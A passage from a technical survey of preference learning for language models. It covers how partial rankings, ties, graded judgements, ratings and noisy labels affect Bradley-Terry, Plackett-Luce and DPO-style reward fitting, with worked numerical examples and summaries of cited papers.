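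Reverse KL keeps more information. Its ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the preferred pool to its frequency in the other. With lists of four, this score is 2.8 for a response better than 90% of those sampled for the prompt, 0.1 for one in the middle and −2.4 for one better than only 10%. The score therefore reflects a response's percentile among the responses to its prompt, however much those responses differ. As with IPO, it depends on which other responses are in the data. If each response appears in only one list, the last-ranked response is never in the preferred pool, so lowering its score reduces the loss without limit.

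The policy's own probabilities can still be in the wrong order, as with IPO. Haldar and colleagues show that preventing this requires $\beta$ to be no larger than the gap in implicit rewards divided by the log-odds with which the reference model favours the worse response. For example, if the reference model makes the middle response 1,000 times as probable as the one at the 90th percentile, the ideal reverse-KL scores correct the order only if $\beta$ is below about 0.38.

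## Partial rankings, ties and graded judgements

An annotator who reads five responses may name only the best one or two, call two of them equal, or rate one "slightly better" than another. Developers usually convert such answers into ordinary preference pairs before training. Some conversions still let a Bradley-Terry model recover the true scores, but others distort the estimated scores no matter how much data there is.

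### Top-k and single-best judgements

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choices from the top, so it needs no new assumption when the annotator stops early. If the annotator ranks the best $k$ responses in a set $S$ and leaves the rest unordered, the product stops after $k$ choices:

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k\succ \text{the rest}\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{|S|}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

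With $k=1$, this is the probability of a single-best choice. The formula exactly equals the total probability of all complete rankings that begin with the same $k$ items in the same order. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, an annotator picks A with probability 0.665, which is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings A, B, C (0.486) and A, C, B (0.179).

The unranked responses appear only in the sums in the denominators, so swapping the scores of two of them does not change the likelihood. A single judgement therefore gives no information about their order, but many judgements together can reveal it. If a thousand people pick their favourite from the same list, B's 24% and C's 9% of first choices show the gap between them. Most preference data has only one judgement per list, so this information has to come from similar responses to other prompts.

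As with complete rankings, this likelihood can also train a policy directly through implicit rewards. Tang and Feng note that earlier work had used the single-best version as a softmax loss, without basing it on a choice model.

When annotators name only the winner, larger sets help most if one response stands out. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies algorithms that search for the best item by choosing which sets to show. Its bound on the number of queries contains the factor $\Theta_k/k$, where $k$ here is the size of the set. $\Theta_k$ is the sum of the $k$ largest values of $e^{r}$, scaled so that the best item has 1. If every other item has 0.01, moving from pairs to sets of five lowers this factor from 0.51 to 0.21. If every other item has 0.99, the factor stays above 0.99.

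### Which pairs to keep

Splitting a complete ranking into all its pairs recovers the true scores, but using only some of the pairs may not. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, give an exact test of whether a rule for choosing pairs recovers the scores when rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. For every pair A and B, among the rankings in which the rule keeps that pair, the odds of A being above B must equal $e^{r_A-r_B}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their true scores.

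The following table shows the results of applying several rules to rankings of A, B and C drawn from the Plackett-Luce model with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The middle columns give the log-odds among the pairs that each rule keeps, and the last column gives the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
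| All pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| First against each of the others | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Neighbours only | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.42 | 1.60, 0.84, 0 |
| Each of the others against the last | 1.52 | 1.05 | 2.58 | 2.58, 1.05, 0 |
| First against last | 1.81 | 1.19 | 3.00 | 3.00, 1.19, 0 |

Keeping only neighbouring pairs understates A's advantage over B, even though those pairs imply all the others. A is directly above B in 55% of the rankings and B is directly above A in 24%, which gives odds of 2.3 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. The rule discards the comparison whenever C falls between them. This happens with A ahead in 18% of the rankings and with B ahead in only 3%, so A loses a larger share of its wins. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that neighbouring pairs give the right answer only if all the scores are equal.

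The good selections of pairs are those that compare the response in each position with either all of the responses below it or none of them. At each stage, the annotator chooses one response from those that remain. Given that the choice is either A or B, the odds of A over B are $e^{r_A-r_B}$ whatever else is on the list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* also relies on this property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pairing the chosen response with all the remaining ones uses only the result of that choice. Pairing it with just the next one, or just the last, also depends on later choices, which differ according to which of A and B has already been chosen.

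Developers can safely split a top-$k$ ranking into pairs, because the rule permits all pairs among the top $k$ and all pairs of a top-$k$ response with an unranked one. When annotators rank the best two of five responses, this gives seven pairs. The rule also permits all pairs among the bottom $k$ of a complete ranking. In simulations with ten items and 100 rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that the error fell as they used more of the top places, while the running time rose. Estimates from neighbouring pairs were worse than those from all pairs on simulated rankings. They also did not approach the reference scores on 5,000 people's sushi rankings, but those scores came from a Plackett-Luce model, which fits that dataset poorly.

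### Judgements with gaps in the middle

Many partial judgements aren't top-k rankings. An annotator may sort responses into good and bad, or reject the worst one and leave the others unordered. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) extends the rule to any partial order. It uses *separators*, which are responses that the annotator ranks below a known group and above all the others. The group above may be empty, but at least one response must be below. Each separator can be paired with every response below it, and no other pairs are safe.

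In one of their examples, the annotator ranks $a$ first, then $b$, $c$ and $d$ with $b$ above $c$, then $e$, then $f$. This ranking implies 13 pairs, but only $a$ and $e$ are separators, so only 6 pairs are kept, namely $a$ against the other five and $e$ against $f$. Even the explicit judgement that $b$ is better than $c$ is dropped, because the annotator did not place $d$ relative to them.

When annotators only sort responses into two groups of at least two, there are no separators and no safe pairs. Rejecting the worst response doesn't create a separator either, and the fourth row of the table shows the error from splitting that judgement anyway. The exact likelihood would give the right scores, but it adds up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit the judgement. This is easy for three responses but quickly becomes impractical for more. If an annotator reports only which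 response belongs in tenth place, the sum has on the order of $9!$ terms, more than 360,000.

Khetan and Oh add two conditions. First, all pairs from one separator must have the same weight. Weights can differ between separators, which affects the precision of the estimates but not what they converge to. Second, the form of the question must be fixed before the annotator answers. If annotators can rank as many responses as they like, and rank more when the differences are obvious, the form of the judgement depends on its content and the guarantee no longer applies.

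### Training on the highest- and lowest-scored responses

The last row of the table describes a popular way to build preference data. Developers sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and keep only the best and the worst. Each prompt then needs only one pair, which has a clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Qwen2 as an example, and Tang and Feng cite several academic studies.

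If the ranking is a random draw from the Plackett-Luce model, this selection exaggerates the gaps between responses. A and C form a pair only when B finishes between them. This happens with A ahead in 48.6% of all rankings and with C ahead in 2.4%, so the odds that A beats C in a selected pair are 20 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. With three responses, the fitted score is, up to a constant, the log-odds that the response is the annotator's first choice. The selection stretches some gaps more than others, so tuning $\beta$ can't fully correct it. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives them 82%, 13% and 4% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%. The exaggeration grows with the length of the list. When the responses are nearly equal, the selection multiplies every gap by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{K-1}$, which is 1.5 for lists of three, 2.1 for five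 and 2.6 for eight.

These figures don't carry over directly to labels from a fixed reward model, because it ranks the same responses in the same order every time. A always beats C, and B never appears in the loss. The best gap between A and C is then infinite, as for any unanimous pair, and it would be infinite for the other pairs too if the developer kept them all. With these labels, the selection mainly determines which responses the policy learns from and how far apart they are. The reward model's errors probably bring back some of the distortion. The highest-scored response of 32 is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and if the policy can't predict these errors from the text, they act like random noise in the ranking.

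Developers who want the scores as well as the order can instead pair the best response with each of the others, or choose two responses at random, regardless of rank. Neither method distorts the gaps between scores under the Plackett-Luce model.

### Ties

An annotator who calls B and C equal gives evidence that their scores are close, but an annotator who leaves them unranked may still have a strong preference. The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Developers can drop them, count each one as half a win for each side, or use a model that includes them.

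One such model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive small differences. The annotator sees the score gap $\Delta$ between two responses plus logistic noise, and declares a tie if the result is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$ in either direction:

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{second wins})=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

A tie has the remaining probability. Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the odds between the two responses at $e^{\Delta}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

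$$P(\text{first wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}\,P(\text{first wins})$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The next table uses $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$, so equally good responses tie half the time in both models. The last two columns give the Bradley-Terry gap after dropping the ties or splitting them.

| Model and true gap | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Gap with ties dropped | Gap with ties split |
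|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Davidson, 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% | 2 | 1 |
| Rao-Kupper, 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Rao-Kupper, 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 2.80 | 1.61 |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties reduces precision but causes no bias, and splitting them at this $\nu$ halves every gap, which a developer can undo by halving $\beta$. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties widens the gaps and splitting them narrows the gaps, in both cases slightly unevenly. So the better shortcut depends on why annotators declare ties, and the win and loss counts alone aren't enough to choose between them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias in preference strength caused by fitting a model without ties to data from people who declare them, and proposes a correction.

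Both models also work for DPO, since they depend only on the score gap. For a clear win, the Rao-Kupper version of the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in implicit rewards. For a tie, it is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

plus a constant, which is smallest at a gap of zero. Wins therefore widen the gap and ties close it. At a gap of 1, a tie pulls the scores together with a force of 0.37 in the Rao-Kupper version and 0.12 in Davidson's.

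Chen, Yang and colleagues tested these losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. For ordinary DPO, the slightly better translation in the tied pair still counted as the winner. For summarisation, they trained a policy with DPO on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

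Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference model and kept the policy closer to that model. Chen, Yang and colleagues explain the second effect with the formula for the ideal policy. If people prefer each response half the time, the best implicit reward gap is zero, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two. Their Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO could use the same pairs, labelled as ties, without the loss in quality. The experiments support labelling near-equal pairs as ties instead of naming a winner, but they are weaker evidence about ties judged by humans, because a metric or a trained policy chose all the tied pairs.

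### Forced choices and discarded disagreement

Some developers don't allow ties. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses and say whether one was slightly better, better or much better. These answers were coded as 1, 2 and 3, with a sign to show which response was preferred. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't rate them as equal, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences.

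Averaging then reintroduced ties. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded their mean to a whole number. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, which they removed as unreliable. They also removed the 10% of pairs in which the three judgements spanned more than two points. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, rose from 0.49 for the raw judgements to 0.88 for the final dataset. Much of this rise follows from the procedure, because it removes the disagreements that kappa measures.

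The procedure also changes what a Bradley-Terry fit estimates. Suppose 73% of people find A slightly better than B, the rest find B slightly better, and three of them judge the pair. A two-to-one split has a mean of a third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is kept only if all three agree. Among the kept labels, the odds favouring A are the cube of the true odds, 20 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, and the fitted reward gap is 3 instead of 1. This may be worthwhile for a reward model that only has to pick the better response, since the labels become less noisy, but it is a large distortion if the gaps should reflect how many people agree.

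### Grades as margins, weights and soft labels

Strength labels such as "slightly better" contain more information than a choice alone. Developers have found three simple ways to include this information in the Bradley-Terry loss, all of which convert a grade into a number that the developer chooses.

The *margin loss*, from the Llama 2 project, subtracts a margin $m$ from the score gap, giving $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$. One set of margins the project tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The *scaled loss*, from Wang and colleagues, instead multiplies the loss by the grade, giving $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The third method, *soft labels*, treats a grade as the share of people who would prefer the response, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for the same four grades, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to that share.

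The table shows the effect of these choices in two cases. In the first, 73% of annotators prefer A, 27% prefer B, and everyone gives the same grade. In the second, everyone prefers A.

| Loss | 73% for A, all "slightly" | 73% for A, all "significantly" | Everyone for A, "slightly" | Everyone for A, "significantly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 1.65 | 3.54 | infinite | infinite |
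| Scaled by 1 or 3 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Soft label of 75% or 95% | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 2.94 |

The margin loss treats the steps between grades as fixed distances on the score scale, so margins of 1, 2 and 3 assume equal spacing. It has the same form as the Rao-Kupper loss for a win, with the margin in place of the threshold. In both, the probabilities $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta-m)$ add up to less than one. The Rao-Kupper model assigns the remainder to ties, but the margin loss has no outcome for it.

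The scaled loss counts one "much better" as three votes of "slightly better", without specifying a distance between the scores. The fitted gap is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the total votes on each side. The weights cancel when both sides use the same grade, but otherwise a minority with stronger preferences can win. If the 73% find A slightly better and the 27% find B much better, B scores 0.10 higher than A. Wang and colleagues compare the weighting to sampling the strong pairs more often. In their tests, the scaled loss gave a more accurate reward model than the plain and margin losses.

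Of the three methods, only soft labels give a unanimous pair a finite gap. They assume that the strength of one person's preference indicates how many other people would agree. The example shares correspond to gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the steps between them grow towards the top. If several annotators judge the same pair, the method also counts their disagreement twice, once in the votes and once in the softened labels, which is why it turns a true gap of 1 into 0.47 or 0.89.

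### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, and that developers have to choose the numbers again whenever the scale changes. They propose *ordinal regression*, a standard method for ordered categories. The grades divide the line of possible score gaps into intervals. An annotator perceives the gap plus logistic noise and reports the interval in which it falls. If the grades run from the strongest preference for the second response to the strongest for the first, the probability of grade $g$ is

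$$P(g)=\sigma(\zeta_g-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_{g-1}-\Delta)$$

where $\zeta_{g-1}$ and $\zeta_g$ are the thresholds at either end of the interval. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability and learns the thresholds together with the scores.

With three grades and thresholds at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, this model is the Rao-Kupper model. With a six-point scale like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a true gap of 1, the model predicts that 27% of annotators will call the first response much better, 23% better and 23% slightly better, and that 27% will prefer the second. The total for the first response is 73%, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the grades add detail without changing the meaning of the gap.

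The thresholds need not be equally spaced. If annotators use "slightly better" for a wide range of differences, the fitted thresholds for that label will be farther apart. But the method assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds for every prompt, and an annotator who calls most things "much better" would need different ones.

Afsharrad and colleagues also try an *all-threshold loss*, which adds up one logistic loss per threshold, each based on whether the gap is on the correct side. A prediction that is three grades off is therefore penalized for being on the wrong side of three thresholds. This loss is no longer the likelihood of a single grade, but it is simple to compute. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on new data.

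Unanimous labels remain a problem even when the thresholds are learned. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model can place every training pair in its correct interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss. They therefore add a regularisation term to keep both finite.

### Ratings of single responses

Annotators can also rate each response on its own, for example from 1 to 5. The simplest way to use these ratings is regression, which trains the reward model to predict the rating by minimizing squared error. This assumes the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ratings are also coarse. In the data from Wang and colleagues, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

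People also use rating scales differently, which is one reason Khetan and Oh prefer to convert ratings into partial orders. But a scale with few levels produces large groups of tied responses and therefore few separators, so their method would discard most of the implied pairs.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, apply ordinal regression to ratings that nobody gave explicitly. They took conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous response. After they removed the neutral cases, 186,000 responses remained in four levels: outright rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. For each of the three boundaries $k$ between levels, the reward model predicts the probability that the level $y$ is higher, and the loss adds up the three logistic losses.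 The score of a response is

$$R=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k)$$

which is the expected level. The loss makes no assumption about spacing, as Peng and colleagues point out, but the score does. It counts the step from rejection to correction as exactly one point, the same as the step from engagement to satisfaction. This doesn't matter for a response with a nearly certain level. It can decide the order between a response that everybody finds passable and one that users either love or reject.

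The levels also measure user satisfaction, which can differ from the quality of the response. Users complained when the chatbot correctly refused a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels. With the correction, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal on 90.4% of sensitive test prompts, up from 28.5%. However, its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should win, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

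*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a rating scale inside the reward model but trains on ordinary pairs. The model gives each response a probability distribution over the ratings instead of a single score. The probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn independently for the second:

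$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x,y_c)\sum_{t<s}p(t\mid x,y_r)$$

If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 and the rejected one a 2 or a 3, the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating is 75%. The other 25% is the chance of equal ratings, which the loss treats as a wrong answer.

The formula uses only the order of the ratings, so the training loss would be the same if they were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. A developer who averages the distribution into one score assumes equal spacing again. Pairs also don't show where a response belongs on the scale, because each comparison moves the chosen response's probability towards the top rating and the rejected one's towards the bottom, whether the pair is excellent against good or poor against terrible. The method can therefore also use labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some responses, which confine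 their probability to the matching part of the scale. Within each part, the comparisons still push the ratings towards the ends, so a response's position there mostly reflects which responses it was compared with.

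## Wrong labels and near-certain preferences

Annotators sometimes record a preference they don't hold. *RE-PO*, which proposes a training method for such data, lists the causes as errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or adversarial labelling. In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators disagree less often as the gap between two responses' scores grows. But someone who labels without reading makes as many mistakes on easy comparisons as on hard ones, and these mistakes distort the fitted scores.

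### Close calls and random flips

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of annotators choose the worse of two responses when the score gap is 1, and fewer than 1% do when it is 5. A *random flip* instead reverses the label with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the gap. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, the share of labels in its favour is

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

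Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response, but labeling errors reverse 20% of the labels. Then 72% + 2% = 74% of the labels favor the first response, and the fitted score gap is 1.05 instead of 2.20. Collecting more labels with the same error rate reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

The bias is worst for clear preferences. With the same flip rate, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57, a gap of 2 becomes 0.99 and a gap of 5 becomes 1.36. The resulting gap can't exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 here. Retuning $\beta$ can't correct the bias because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. The two responses stay in the correct order as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

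A single pair can't reveal flipped labels, because a 74% share could equally come from a true preference of 74%, but several pairs together can give a hint. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the flipped labels imply a gap of 0.57 for A over B and the same for B over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these should add up to a gap of 1.14 for A over C, but the labels imply 0.99. Other departures from the model can produce the same mismatch. Mallows-RMJ goes to the opposite extreme and attributes all dissent to a constant error rate.

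### Corrections that use the flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) discusses three ways to account for flipped labels in the loss. Below, $\Delta$ is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, and $L(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is the ordinary loss.

The most direct way is to write down the probability of the label, flips included, and take its negative logarithm:

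$$L_{\text{flip}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

With enough votes on a pair, this loss recovers the true gap, because the expression in brackets matches the 74% in the data exactly when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the loss, averaged over label flips, differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Its value does differ, but its minimum is still at the true gap.

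*Label smoothing* takes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible labels:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)=L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\Delta$$

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, suggested this version in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It treats every label as an 80% soft label, and minimizing it lowers an upper bound on $L_{\text{flip}}$. The second form of the equation, which follows from $L(-\Delta)=L(\Delta)+\Delta$, shows that smoothing adds a penalty on wide gaps. Flipped labels have already narrowed the gaps, and smoothing narrows them further. In the example, the fitted share falls from 74% to 64% and the gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

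Smoothing helps by limiting overfitting, but it doesn't correct the bias. Under the ordinary loss, a pair with a single label has no finite best gap, and smoothing sets it to 1.39. This limits how closely a large network can fit each wrong label, which may explain why smoothed reward models did better on noisy data in work cited by Chowdhury and colleagues.

Their own method, robust DPO, changes the sign of the second term and rescales:

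$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}=L(\Delta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

To see why this works, suppose a pair's correct label has gap $\Delta$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the observed label is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta)-\varepsilon L(-\Delta)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is wrong, and $L(\Delta)$ and $L(-\Delta)$ swap. On average, the $L(-\Delta)$ terms cancel, leaving $(1-2\varepsilon)L(\Delta)$, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss on clean labels. In the example, the fitted share is (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 90%, and the gap returns to 2.20.

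The correction has a drawback when each pair has only one label, as in most preference data. The ordinary loss pushes less as the gap widens, but at a flip rate of 20%, the push from robust DPO never drops below a third of the ordinary loss's maximum. If the network can treat a pair as an isolated case, the gap therefore grows faster than under ordinary DPO, even if the label is wrong. Robust DPO relies on conflicting labels for similar pairs to limit the gaps.

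Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a policy with $d$ adjustable weights and $n$ comparisons, the shortfall in average reward is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

To keep the same bound, a developer needs 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant, and that the reference model's responses cover those features well. Chowdhury and colleagues also added noise to data on film reviews and on helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary DPO got much worse at high noise rates, while robust DPO degraded less than both ordinary and smoothed DPO.

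Their theory assumes the flip rate is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. If the held-out labels are flipped at the same rate, ordinary log loss favours no correction, because the uncorrected fit best predicts these noisy labels. Overestimating the flip rate also does more harm than underestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the example gap is 1.39, which is still better than the uncorrected 1.05. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the corrected share is 103%, and the loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

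### Bounded losses

Losses can also limit how much any one label matters, as with the Savage loss, $\sigma(-\Delta)^2$, and the sigmoid loss from smoothed Mallows-RMJ, $\sigma(-\Delta)$. The table compares these two with the other losses for a 90% preference and a 20% flip rate. The last column gives the push from a single label that contradicts a fitted gap of 5.

| Loss | Needs the flip rate | Fitted gap (true gap 2.20) | Push from a contradicting label |
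|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | no | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | a chosen rate | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Robust DPO | yes | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Flip likelihood | yes | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| Savage | no | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | no | infinite | 0.01 |

If a pair has many labels, the Savage loss converges to the same biased gap as the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss's values for the two possible labels add to 1, so random flips turn its average into $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(-\Delta)$, which has the same minimum. It therefore needs no estimate of the flip rate $\varepsilon$, but it still captures only which response the majority of labels favors, not how large that majority is.

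The flip likelihood is bounded too, and Bayes' rule explains its small gradient. If the fitted gap is 5 against the label and 20% of labels are flipped, this label has a 97% chance of being flipped, so it has little effect on training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) similarly weighs three possibilities for each pair: the label is correct, the label is reversed, or the responses are tied, which covers close calls. In its test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with labels swapped on 5% to 30% of the training pairs, this method had the best results at every rate, followed by ROPO.

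Like smoothed Mallows-RMJ, all these methods barely correct scores that are badly wrong. Robust DPO avoids this weakness because its gradient is largest when the label contradicts the scores.

### One misplaced response

A ranking can be wrong in more ways than a pair can. Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator mistakenly puts D first, leaving the others in order. The Plackett-Luce loss rises by 3, all of it from the first choice. A sum over all pairs rises by 6, because the mistake reverses three pairs with gaps of 3, 2 and 1. The exact Mallows loss, with Kendall's distance or the reverse major index, rises by three times $-\log\phi$. If D's score were −10, the mistake would raise the first two losses by much more but the Mallows loss by the same amount, because the Mallows loss depends only on the order of the scores.

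The gradient from the misplaced ranking pushes D's score up by 0.97 under Plackett-Luce and by 2.56 under the sum over pairs. A correct ranking pushes it down by 0.39 and 0.44, respectively. At these scores, one bad ranking therefore offsets about two and a half good ones under Plackett-Luce and about six under the sum over pairs, because the pairwise loss counts the same mistake three times. Averaging over the pairs, as OpenAI did, shrinks all of the pairwise gradients equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

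The next table gives the scores each fit would reach with unlimited data if 20% of rankings contained an error. The correct rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. In the first two rows, the error swaps a random pair of adjacent responses, and in the last two, it moves the lowest-ranked response to the top.

| Error and loss | A over B | B over C | A over C |
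|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours swapped, Plackett-Luce | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.69 |
| Neighbours swapped, all pairs | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Last moved to first, Plackett-Luce | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| Last moved to first, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.21 |

The kind of error matters much more than the loss. A Mallows-RMJ fit that uses only the first choices still finds the right order in both cases. But once more than about 25% of rankings have the last response at the top, annotators appear to pick C first more often than B, and the fit puts C above B. The other two losses also use the lower places, which gives them some evidence against that mistake.

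### Near-certain preferences

A small error in a vote share matters most when the share is close to 0 or 1. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how such errors affect predictions about pairs that nobody compared. If the dataset compares A with B and B with C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the odds of A over C by multiplying the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C.

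Suppose 99% of people prefer A to B and 99% prefer C to B. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts an even split between A and C. If just nine more people in every thousand prefer A to B, raising that share to 99.9%, the predicted share preferring A to C rises from 50% to 91%.

The score gap between A and B grew from 4.6 to 6.9, and the gap between A and C grew by the same 2.3, but the vote share for A over B barely changed because it is near the flat end of the logistic curve. Random flips are therefore especially harmful when preferences are nearly certain. If the true shares are 99.9% for A over B and 1% for B over C, a 1% flip rate on both pairs lowers the prediction for A over C from 91% to 65%.

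Xu and Kankanhalli call a prediction *M-sensitive* if it changes more than $M$ times as fast as one of the shares it depends on. When the two shares are 99% and 1%, the prediction changes about 25 times as fast. They prove that any model in which the preference probability is a smooth, increasing function of the score gap, running from 0 to 1, has $M$-sensitive predictions for every $M$. This includes Thurstone's model. For the Bradley-Terry model, they calculate that predictions are $M$-sensitive in 7% of the square of possible shares for $M=2$ and in 0.3% for $M=10$.

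Those areas matter because some reward models often predict near-certain preferences. On 8,552 pairs of test responses from Anthropic's dataset, one 70-billion-parameter reward model gave the chosen response a probability of at least 99% in 21% of pairs. An older, smaller model did so in 2%. Poor calibration probably explains part of this difference, because the large model also gave the chosen response a probability below 5% in 14% of pairs.

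Xu and Kankanhalli give an example where this matters. For a question about a poison that would make someone ill, the large model gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 99.9% chance of beating a detailed harmful answer. Adding a sentence of reluctance to the reply lowered that chance only to 98.2%. But against a shortened version of the harmful answer, the original reply had a 95% chance of winning and the extended one only 44%. The added sentence had lowered the reply's score by more than 3 points, yet its chance of beating the detailed answer had barely changed.

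#### Longer rankings

A second theorem compares pairs with rankings of $K$ responses. For every $K>2$ and $M>1$, the sensitive region of the Plackett-Luce model is smaller than that of the Bradley-Terry model. Its area is

$$\frac{\beta^2}{6\alpha M^2},\qquad \alpha>1,\quad 0<\beta<1$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the score gaps ($\beta$ here is not the penalty strength). Longer rankings increase $\alpha$ and reduce $\beta$, so the region shrinks further. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings may make alignment more robust.

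The theorem only weakly supports this. It compares the probability of a complete ranking with that of a single pair, and the probability of a complete ranking tends to be small, so it has less room to change. Both models use the same formula for the probability that A beats C, so if the estimated shares for the other two pairs shift by the same amount in both, this prediction does too. Rankings could still help by making the score estimates more precise or by including A and C in the same list, but the theorem covers neither effect.

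The experiments don't test it either, because they use DPO on pairs only. Xu and Kankanhalli trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples, the second beat the third in a share that they varied from 0% to 100%, and the data never compared the first with the third. Some small changes in the data moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. When they replaced the 99% with 50%, the changes were more gradual. But not all the jumps happened in the regions that are sensitive according to the theory, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the language model's existing biases and difficulties in training are the reason.

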